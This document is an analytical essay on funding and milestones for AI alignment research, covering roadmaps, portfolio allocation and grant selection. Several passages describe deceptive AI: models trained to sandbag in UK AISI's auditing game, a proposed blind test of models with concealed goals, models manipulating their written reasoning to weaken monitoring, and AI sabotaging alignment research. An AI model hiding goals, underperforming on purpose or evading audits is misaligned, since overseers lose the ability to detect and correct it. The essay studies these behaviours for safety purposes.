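| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | Moderate | Ran the checks, then stopped doing them routinely |
| Assess models' behaviour systematically | High | Reported for every model it assessed |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behaviour alone reveals | Moderate | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent reports on new models |
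| Thoroughly test its own arguments for alignment, probably with deliberately misaligned models | High | Did this, but less extensively than it had intended |

Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19, eighteen days after the deadline, and said it would spend more time thinking about which goals are most effective for alignment. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal. The nearest thing to one is a plan, due on January 1, 2027, to monitor the company's internal AI development much more closely, including for worrying behaviour by AI systems.

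Anthropic planned to check the data and rewards that shape its models for serious conflicts with the constitution, of a kind that Claude itself could detect. It set up and ran the process, which found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later run on another sample flagged nothing at all. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but two checks can also agree because they both miss the same problems. Hiding 20 known bad examples in the sample and counting how many the process found would show how reliably it detects problems, but Anthropic's update mentions no such test. The company therefore delivered the process it had planned without settling whether there were serious conflicts that both checks missed.

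Anthropic had high confidence in the part that fell short, testing the arguments for alignment. The company had warned in February that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough. It never specified how many exercises would be enough or how hard they should be, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell.

By contrast, the goal on jailbreaks, which Anthropic met early, included a comparison. The company's automated system attempted eight questions from the bug bounty against three generations of safeguards. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Even this result doesn't fully match the original goal, which covered chemical and biological weapons, because the comparison covered only biological ones.

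Most of the other goals that Anthropic completed by October were deliverables, including an internal report on data retention, the choice of two ambitious security projects, a policy framework, and a prototype that checks which model produced an output. The company also moved one security deadline from May to September so that staff could work on another security goal. It later reported that it had broadly achieved the delayed goal, although it had not focused on the physical security part.

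### Do public goals force progress?

Anthropic (2026) hopes the roadmap will act as a "forcing function" that pressures departments with different priorities to work together. The company finished several goals on time or early, but nobody knows whether it would have done so without the roadmap. Anthropic doesn't think a public date always helps. In May it decided not to set another dated goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure.

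Critics compare the roadmap with earlier versions of the policy, which implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped that promise in the update that introduced the roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also objects that Anthropic only has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and that it decides for itself whether the argument is strong.

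In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund share the worry about self-grading but are more positive overall. They point out that the old promise always had an escape clause, and that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because it might then have to pause. They would rather have a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it won't follow.

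Both criticisms are right, and both suggest that the more an organisation stands to lose from a result, the less it should be the one to judge that result. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals. This suits research particularly well, because a company can control how many people work on a question even when it can't control what they find.

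### OpenAI's automated researchers

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The company met the first target on time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an intern in this sense must complete clearly specified research tasks that people give it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

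By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. That figure measures how much work people hand to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace. Success rates on researchers' tasks had generally risen since January. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

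The announcement gives no success rate or level of human help that would have counted as missing the target. It is good evidence that agents now do a great deal of research, but it gives outsiders little idea how far OpenAI is from its 2028 target. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

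OpenAI writes in the announcement that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement and remains aligned, and it sets no date for working this out. An alignment programme can still use the 2028 target as a deadline. A method for checking an automated researcher's work would then need its first serious test by about mid-2027, to leave time to fix it and test it again.

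The same announcement describes what happened after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments in August. Over the next week, the share of training experiments using models of that class fell sharply, and the computing power used for them fell by 59.2%. Extra experiments on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A funder who plans to stop a line of work should therefore decide beforehand where its people and computers will go, since they will move to other work.

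### Goals without dates

In 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a checklist of what a leading AI company would need to achieve. He tied its goals to AI capabilities instead of dates. The checklist has 19 goals for the period before AI can do any job a person can do remotely, and 6 for the period when it first can. He listed none for the period after that, when AI is broadly superhuman, because he hoped none would be left.

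This order makes sense for alignment, because a safety method has to be ready before the system that needs it, whenever that system arrives. But most of the goals have no clear test for whether they have been met. One is to get interpretability "to the point of making strong assurances", and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether researchers had reached that point. A commenter on the checklist complained that one of the most important goals, a complete solution to alignment before AI becomes much more capable than people, had no concrete research bets that people were already testing.

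Bowman suggested a good check for the wording of a safety policy. He imagined a company giving the policy to someone who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, that person should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. The same check works for milestones. "Auditors find 16 of 20 hidden goals" is a better milestone than "auditors complete a thorough test", because a sceptic and an enthusiast would have to agree on whether it had been met.

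### A milestone for detecting hidden goals

Suppose a team is developing a method for finding goals that a model hides from its users. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test at UK AISI. One group trained two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group had to work out which were which.

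To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% sure about each underperforming model and no more than 50% suspicious of each harmless one, and support their accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. Their methods had mostly worked in an easy practice round. In the real round, after 160 hours, they judged one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they judged two correctly.

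A milestone for the new method could use the same design with more models to test whether auditors who use the method find hidden goals that other auditors miss. The test should cover the whole audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested on their own often failed to help the agent using them.

An outside group prepares 40 models. It gives 20 of them a hidden goal, such as steering users towards one company's products, and trains them to conceal it. The other 20 have only harmless quirks. The group uses at least four training methods, including one that the developers of the new auditing method have never seen. Two equally experienced teams audit all 40 models, one with the new auditing method and one without, and neither knows how many have a hidden goal. A team gets credit for finding a hidden goal only if it describes the goal correctly, so it can't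 win by flagging every model. At the pace of the first 160 hours at UK AISI, auditing the 40 models would take a team of eight people four weeks.

Before the test, the funder publishes this table and agrees to apply the first row that fits:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The team without the method finds 15 or more hidden goals | Draw no conclusion, and repeat the test with harder models |
| The team with the method finds at least 16, at least 4 more than the other team, and accuses no more than 2 harmless models | Pay for a one-year trial in real audits, alongside existing checks |
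| The team with the method finds 10 or fewer, or no more than the other team, or accuses 6 or more harmless models | Stop funding the method, publish the results and pay salaries for six more months |
| Anything else | Pay for four months of repairs, then one retest with new models |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the funder can calculate how often chance would mislead her. If the models are independent tests, a method that finds 60% of hidden goals has about a 5% chance of finding 16 or more out of 20, while one that finds 90% has a 96% chance. With only two such models, as at UK AISI, the weaker method would find both hidden goals 36% of the time. A method that wrongly flags 30% of harmless models as having hidden goals has about a 4% chance of flagging two or fewer out of 20. In practice, models trained by the same method may share a weakness, so the judges should also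 publish the results for each training method.

The test ends by June 30, 2027, and the funder announces her decision within two weeks. If a company wants to rely on the method before then, the team runs the test sooner. Even if the method needs four months of repairs and a retest, the team will have an answer before OpenAI's target date of March 2028.

Three judges keep the list of which models have hidden goals and decide whether each description is correct. They did not build the method, train the models or choose the project, and their jobs don't depend on the grant. They cannot change the thresholds. If the funder departs from the table after seeing the results, she publishes her reasons next to the original table.

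A practice round with a few easy models is worth running first, to check that nobody leaks the answers. The practice score shouldn't count towards the result, because UK AISI's auditors did much better in their practice round than in the real test.

### How ready is the method?

The nine technology readiness levels that GAO uses for weapons can also describe a method like this one:

| Level | Progress of the method |
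|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers notice that a hidden goal leaves a trace inside a model |
| 2 | They propose a way to detect the trace |
| 3 | The central idea works on one model that they trained themselves |
| 4 | The complete method works on several of their own models |
| 5 | It finds goals that other people planted, in a blind test |
| 6 | It does the same on one of the most capable current models |
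| 7 | Auditors use it on a real model before release, and it finds a fault that nobody planted |
| 8 | It passes every check that a company requires for routine use |
| 9 | It works in routine audits of several models |

Passing the 40-model test would put the method at level 5, or at level 6 if an AI company let the outside group plant goals in one of its best models.

The scale stops working properly near the top. An aircraft sensor that works in flight today will face much the same conditions next year, but an alignment method has to work on the next model, which may be better at recognising an audit and hiding from it. A method can therefore drop to a lower level even if nobody changes it, and nobody can test it in advance on a model that doesn't exist yet. Companies already monitor models' written reasoning in routine use, which would put that method at level 9. But according to Kahn,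 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that the newest models can manipulate what they write.

A readiness level should therefore name the model it applies to, as in "level 6 on GPT-6 Astra". "Level 6" alone could mislead someone who plans to use the method on Astra's successor. Researchers can also repeat the blind test on each new generation. If the method finds 18, 16 and then 13 hidden goals out of 20, nobody should count on it finding 16 next time. Even a steady score doesn't rule out a sudden drop, because a future model might be the first to recognise the method. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many differently trained models, since nobody knows which will best resemble future ones.

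### Will researchers choose easy problems?

People whose funding depends on a milestone have a reason to propose one they are sure to meet. In the lemonade experiment, people explored less when they faced an early profit target. Anthropic's roadmap may contain a milder example of this caution. The company was highly confident that it would finish its report on data retention and choose its security projects, and it did both.

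Learning milestones reduce this incentive, because a team succeeds by getting a reliable answer even if its method fails. They don't remove it, because the team can still choose an easy question. A funder can look for easy questions by asking several outsiders to predict the result before work starts. If they are all 95% sure that the method will work, nobody is likely to learn much from the test, and the team should try a harder version. Questions on which well-informed people disagree are usually more valuable, if the answer would change what the funder does.

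Numerical forecasts also allow a company to check its goals as a set. If it gives each of ten goals a 60% chance, it should expect to meet about six. If it meets all ten, the goals were probably too easy or the grading too generous. This check isn't possible with Anthropic's ratings of "moderate" and "high" confidence.

The objection still holds for some research. Nobody can yet design a blind test for a mathematical theory of what it means for an AI system to share a person's goals, and a theorist who had to promise one by June would probably switch to a smaller problem. Bowman warned that overly detailed requirements, written too early, could commit a company to costly busywork. For this sort of research, a limit on time and money is better than a pass mark. The funder can also ask the theorist to write down, once a year, what discovery would convince her she was on the wrong track. If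 she can't think of one, the funder should ask another theorist to suggest one before renewing the grant.

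## How should people and money be divided among alignment approaches?

How many projects of each kind a funder should start depends on what other people are already doing, how the approaches might fail, and how long the work can take. A milestone can show her whether one project deserves more money, but not how many to start.

### Where the people and money are now

A count of organisations in September 2025 found about 620 people working on technical AI safety, roughly double the number three years earlier. Technical safety includes alignment but also other work, such as protecting models from attack. About 120 of these people worked at interpretability groups and 100 at groups that mainly run evaluations. Only about a dozen worked mainly on mathematical theory.

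These numbers are rough. The count puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and it lists one group twice. It also leaves out researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations, and there may be many of them. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026, or 8.3% of their total. Only about one in six of these papers had a visible link to a safety organisation or funder.

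Interpretability leads by this measure too, with 28% of the safety papers at the main conferences since 2019. Only 9 of 2,328 papers were about AI control, which means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. But much safety research never appears at these conferences, so the low figure may mainly reflect where control researchers publish.

Money is growing much faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the main funders:

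| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
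| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

Many of these figures are estimates, and some money appears in two rows. They cover all AI safety, including policy work, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own research. They also don't show how much each approach receives.

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total in the table, so funding depends heavily on one organisation. One of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year. Other funders use different judges, but if Coefficient's staff wrongly reject an idea, its supporters have to compete for the remaining money, which is less than half of the total.

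### Sixty small grants and one large one

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a deliberately broad portfolio. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and reached £27 million as more backers joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

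The average grant is therefore about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million, and says that recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's own researchers. The projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Three of them show the variety:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with goals of its own.
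- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget things.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

These projects would probably fail for different reasons. LawZero's checker might develop goals anyway, the economists' models might describe AI systems badly, and the training method might be predictable but still produce an unsafe model. But projects from different academic fields can still fail for the same reason. An economist and a mathematician may both assume that someone can write down what an AI system ought to do, and both their projects will fail if nobody can.

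OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money and says its grant did not influence the selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should test different assumptions from those of the big AI companies and do "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on stronger systems. That is a good reason for a company to fund outsiders.

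UK AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Follow-up money to expand good projects matters for a portfolio like this one, because £450,000 may be enough to show that an idea is promising but is rarely enough to develop it fully.

Coefficient Giving has made a much more concentrated bet. It gave $160 million, more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. The $52 million therefore depends on the organisation's growth rather than its research results.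 However, Resolution plans to work on several related research areas and pass some money to other groups, so the grant isn't a bet on a single idea.

### Twelve teams

Whether a funder should spread her money or concentrate it depends on how much she knows. Suppose she can pay for twelve teams and is considering three families of approaches. The teams in each family rely on the same assumption. If it holds, each team has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. A family with n teams, whose assumption has probability q, therefore has a q × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) chance of at least one success.

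If each family's assumption has a 50% chance of holding, four teams in one family have about a 30% chance of producing a success. Twelve teams split evenly among the three families have a 65% chance. Twelve teams in one family have only a 47% chance, because adding teams can't raise the chance of success above the 50% chance that the family's assumption holds.

The answer changes if the assumptions have chances of 80%, 20% and 20%. Twelve teams in the strongest family then succeed 74.5% of the time, against 59% for an even spread. But the funder has to know which family is the strongest. If she puts all twelve teams in one of the weak ones by mistake, her chance drops to 19%. She could also compromise by putting eight teams in her favourite family and two in each of the others:

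| Teams in each family | All assumptions at 50% | 80%, 20%, 20%, and her favourite is the strongest | 80%, 20%, 20%, but her favourite is a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 65% | 59% | 59% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 61% | 71% | 45% |
| 12, 0, 0 | 47% | 74.5% | 19% |

The compromise does slightly worse than full concentration when she is right and much better when she is wrong. Suppose she knows that one family is at 80% and the others are at 20%. Spreading the teams evenly is best if she is less than 53% sure which family is the strong one, the compromise is best from 53% to 89%, and full concentration is best above that. Few alignment funders should be 89% sure, given how many experienced researchers may have misread the evidence about neurons and built years of work on that misreading.

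### When one success is not enough

Those calculations assume that one success solves the problem, but some methods are useful only together. For example, a training method that usually produces well-behaved models needs a reliable test to catch the exceptions, and the test is not much use if nobody can train a model that passes it.

Suppose the funder needs both a training method and a test, and each team again has an independent 20% chance of success. If all twelve teams work on training, she has no chance of getting both. If six teams work on each, she gets both 54% of the time. If the solution needs three parts and four teams work on each, she gets all three 21% of the time.

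A programme that needs several parts to succeed may do better by putting most of its teams on the less promising work, contrary to the usual advice. Suppose it has twelve teams, and each has a 40% chance of success if it works on training and a 10% chance if it works on testing. If either a training method or a test would be enough, all twelve should work on training. If the programme needs both, the best split is four teams on training and eight on testing, which succeeds about half the time. Putting eight on training and four on testing would lower the chance to 34%.

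A funder can look for missing parts by asking each team what else would have to exist before anyone could use its result. Working backwards from a safety case, as UK AISI does, also reveals missing parts, because they show up as steps that nobody can justify. Many real methods are less extreme than either example. For instance, two imperfect monitors that miss different problems are better than one, even if neither is essential.

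### Easy, intermediate and hard versions of the problem

The right mix also depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to align advanced AI, and the main dangers come from elsewhere, such as deliberate misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a lot of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

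Anthropic planned for three scenarios rather than trying to work out which was true. It proposed developing both better methods for making AI safe and better tests of how safe a system is. In the optimistic scenario, tests would confirm that ordinary methods had worked. In the intermediate one, the new methods might prevent a catastrophe, and tests would be needed to show that the remaining risk was low. In the pessimistic one, the methods would fail, and tests would help convince governments and other companies to stop.

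Better tests are therefore useful in all three scenarios, while a better training method matters most in the intermediate one. This is a strong argument for giving tests a large share of the money, and it adds to the earlier finding that a more accurate test can be worth more than several extra approaches.

The plan's main difficulty, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios may look alike until very powerful systems exist, so good results from today's models could fit either. The company needs a way to recognise the pessimistic scenario before it is too late to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders could rely on that promise more easily if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

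### Short and long timelines

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct research on a danger that may be decades away is often more useful later, because people can then see the problem more clearly. Other work is better done early. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small, and a person who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Some research also has to happen in a long sequence of steps, so adding staff later can't make up for a late start. Ord recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and turning more towards direct research after that.

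That decade is over, and many researchers expect powerful AI much sooner than they did then. This makes training new people less attractive, though newcomers can still quickly make up for the time spent training them. If a researcher spends a year training two newcomers who then each do half as much useful work as she does, they make up for her lost year by the end of the second year. If AI systems take over most research eighteen months after the training starts, the newcomers will have made up for only half of it.

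Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that the field might be giving too little attention to scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if they are fairly unlikely. In those scenarios, the people already working on the problem are nearly all the help there will be, whereas many more will have time to join them if AI comes late.

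For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes soon, with 10 teams having worked on the problem by then, and an 80% chance that it comes late, with 100 teams having worked on it. If each doubling of the number of teams adds the same benefit, the benefit of one extra team is proportional to 1 divided by the number of teams. An extra team preparing for the early scenario is then worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02, while one preparing for the late scenario is worth 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008. The team preparing for the early scenario is worth two and a half times as much, even though that scenario is only a quarter as likely.

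A team may, however, achieve much less when it has little time. If the extra team would be less than 40% as effective in the early scenario, preparing for the late one becomes the better choice again. The argument also assumes that enough people will join the field in time to do the slow work. This is uncertain, and they may not come if every funder expects someone else to pay for that work. But preparation for an early date is still useful if AI comes late, as long as the results apply to later systems.

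Coefficient Giving divides its staff to handle uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for arrival within the next few years, while its other AI teams specialise by topic and hedge across early and late dates. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it comes later. Coefficient also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

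### Moving the deadline

An AI company can partly choose the arrival date, which models like Cotton-Barratt's treat as outside researchers' control. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several decisions that Amodei announced in late November 2026 and that slowed Anthropic down. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improved. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

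The release pause helps less with alignment than with preventing misuse, though it delays when the public starts to depend on a new model. The pretraining delay gives alignment researchers at least six more weeks before the next generation of models. That is enough for a four-week audit of 40 models, like the one proposed earlier, but not for four months of repairs if the method fails.

Anthropic's staff changes may matter more than the six extra weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about a sixth of the 620 in the whole field according to the 2025 count, though not all of those being moved will work on alignment. Six extra weeks give 100 researchers about 12 person-years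 of work, while 100 extra researchers add 100 person-years in a year, less the time they need to learn a new subject.

Critics think the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic has also continued smaller research projects that will recover some of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

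If a slowdown of several years is possible, some slow approaches become worth funding. A theory that would take eight years to develop is a poor choice for someone who is certain powerful AI will arrive in three, but a much better one if governments might agree to wait. Research can also affect the deadline. A convincing demonstration that current methods fail on stronger models would give companies and governments a better reason to delay, even if it didn't produce a method that works.

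### Who should choose the projects?

Most public funders ask several experts to score each proposal and then back those with the best scores. ARPA-E also collects scores, but lets its programme directors ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the directors' choices with those that a ranking by score would have produced, using 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 with an average of three reviews each.

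About half of the projects that the directors funded would have been rejected if proposals had been chosen by average score alone. When two proposals had the same average, the directors were more likely to fund the one that reviewers disagreed about. They especially favoured proposals with at least one very high score, even if another reviewer had given a very low one. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 therefore tended to do better than one with three 3s. The directors also favoured proposals that reviewers described as creative, even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for average score.

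The researchers then checked 165 completed projects for publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. In 13 of 15 comparisons, low-scoring projects did not differ significantly from high-scoring ones. In the other two, projects with a very low score from one reviewer were less likely to lead to a patent application or to any visible result. The directors seem to have taken on more disputed ideas without a clear loss in short-term performance.

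The study can't show that their choices were better than the reviewers', because nobody knows how the rejected high-scoring proposals would have done, and it can take decades to tell how valuable an energy technology is. Among proposals with three or more reviews, the preference for those that reviewers disagreed about was no longer statistically significant, though the preference for those with at least one very high score was stronger.

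The directors also saw the whole programme, which is an advantage when building a portfolio. Half of the reviewers saw six proposals or fewer, so they couldn't easily tell whether a proposal added something different. Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they deliberately chose a mixture of technical approaches. Seeing the whole programme also makes it easier to notice when several teams depend on the same assumption.

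A director who has the wrong idea about a field can repeat the same mistake in every grant. One Survival and Flourishing Fund scheme reduces this risk by giving around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, according to Manifund. An idea that one of them dislikes can still win support from another. This works only if they think differently, and they may think alike if they know one another and read the same essays.

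People who can do this work are also in short supply. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000 a grant, $30 million would mean 50 grants a year. Making a few large grants is much easier. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it says that staff time is the main limit on its work.

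The shortage of people who can judge research may therefore push funders to concentrate their money on a few approaches, even when spreading it more widely would be more likely to succeed. Coefficient has responded by simplifying approval, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. Faster approval doesn't make it easier to tell which research will work.

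### When attempts are cheap and judging is not

AI systems are likely to make that problem worse, because they reduce the effort of trying an idea more than the effort of judging the result. OpenAI's researchers already hand a lot of work to agents. Resolution plans to use AI for much of its theoretical work, arguing that leading systems can now make real progress on theory.

Suppose a funder has a budget of 120, each attempt costs 9, and judging its result costs 1. She can afford 12 attempts and spends 10% of her money on judging. If AI makes each attempt 100 times cheaper, she can afford 110 attempts, only about nine times as many, and 92% of her money now goes on judging. Making attempts even cheaper would hardly help, because she could never judge more than 120.

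Cheap attempts may also be worse on average. Suppose only one in 100 is good, and a test passes every good attempt and one in five bad ones. About 21 of every 100 attempts will pass, and someone still has to examine all 21 closely to find the good one. If the AI system can see the test, it may also learn to produce bad work that passes.

This is one reason Resolution prefers theory. It says theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than work that aims to improve an experimental score. A computer can check a formal proof completely, so judging also becomes easy. But the proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and definitions. If an AI system proves that a training method produces honest models, people still have to decide whether the definition of honesty covers the kinds of deception they care about.

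Results from 2026 on experimental work are mixed. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's automated auditor both did most of the work on their tasks, but human judgement still made a large difference. A model that does alignment research might sabotage it, so UK AISI tests for this. Lifland doubts that AI assistance will bring a reliable solution within a year or two.

The best way to divide teams also changes when attempts are cheap enough to fund many more of them. With twelve teams and three families whose assumptions had an 80%, 20% and 20% chance of being true, the funder did best by putting every team in the strongest family. With 120 teams, doing so gives an 80% chance of success, while spreading them evenly gives 87%. If a family's assumption is true, at least one of its first 40 teams will almost certainly succeed, so another 80 add almost nothing. She gains more by funding a new family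 with a different assumption, even an unlikely one.

AI systems may not produce varied ideas on their own, since hundreds of copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. A funder could use models from several companies and ask some researchers to develop their ideas before seeing what the models suggest. As attempts take fewer resources, the funder should move more people from producing results to checking them and looking for unquestioned assumptions.
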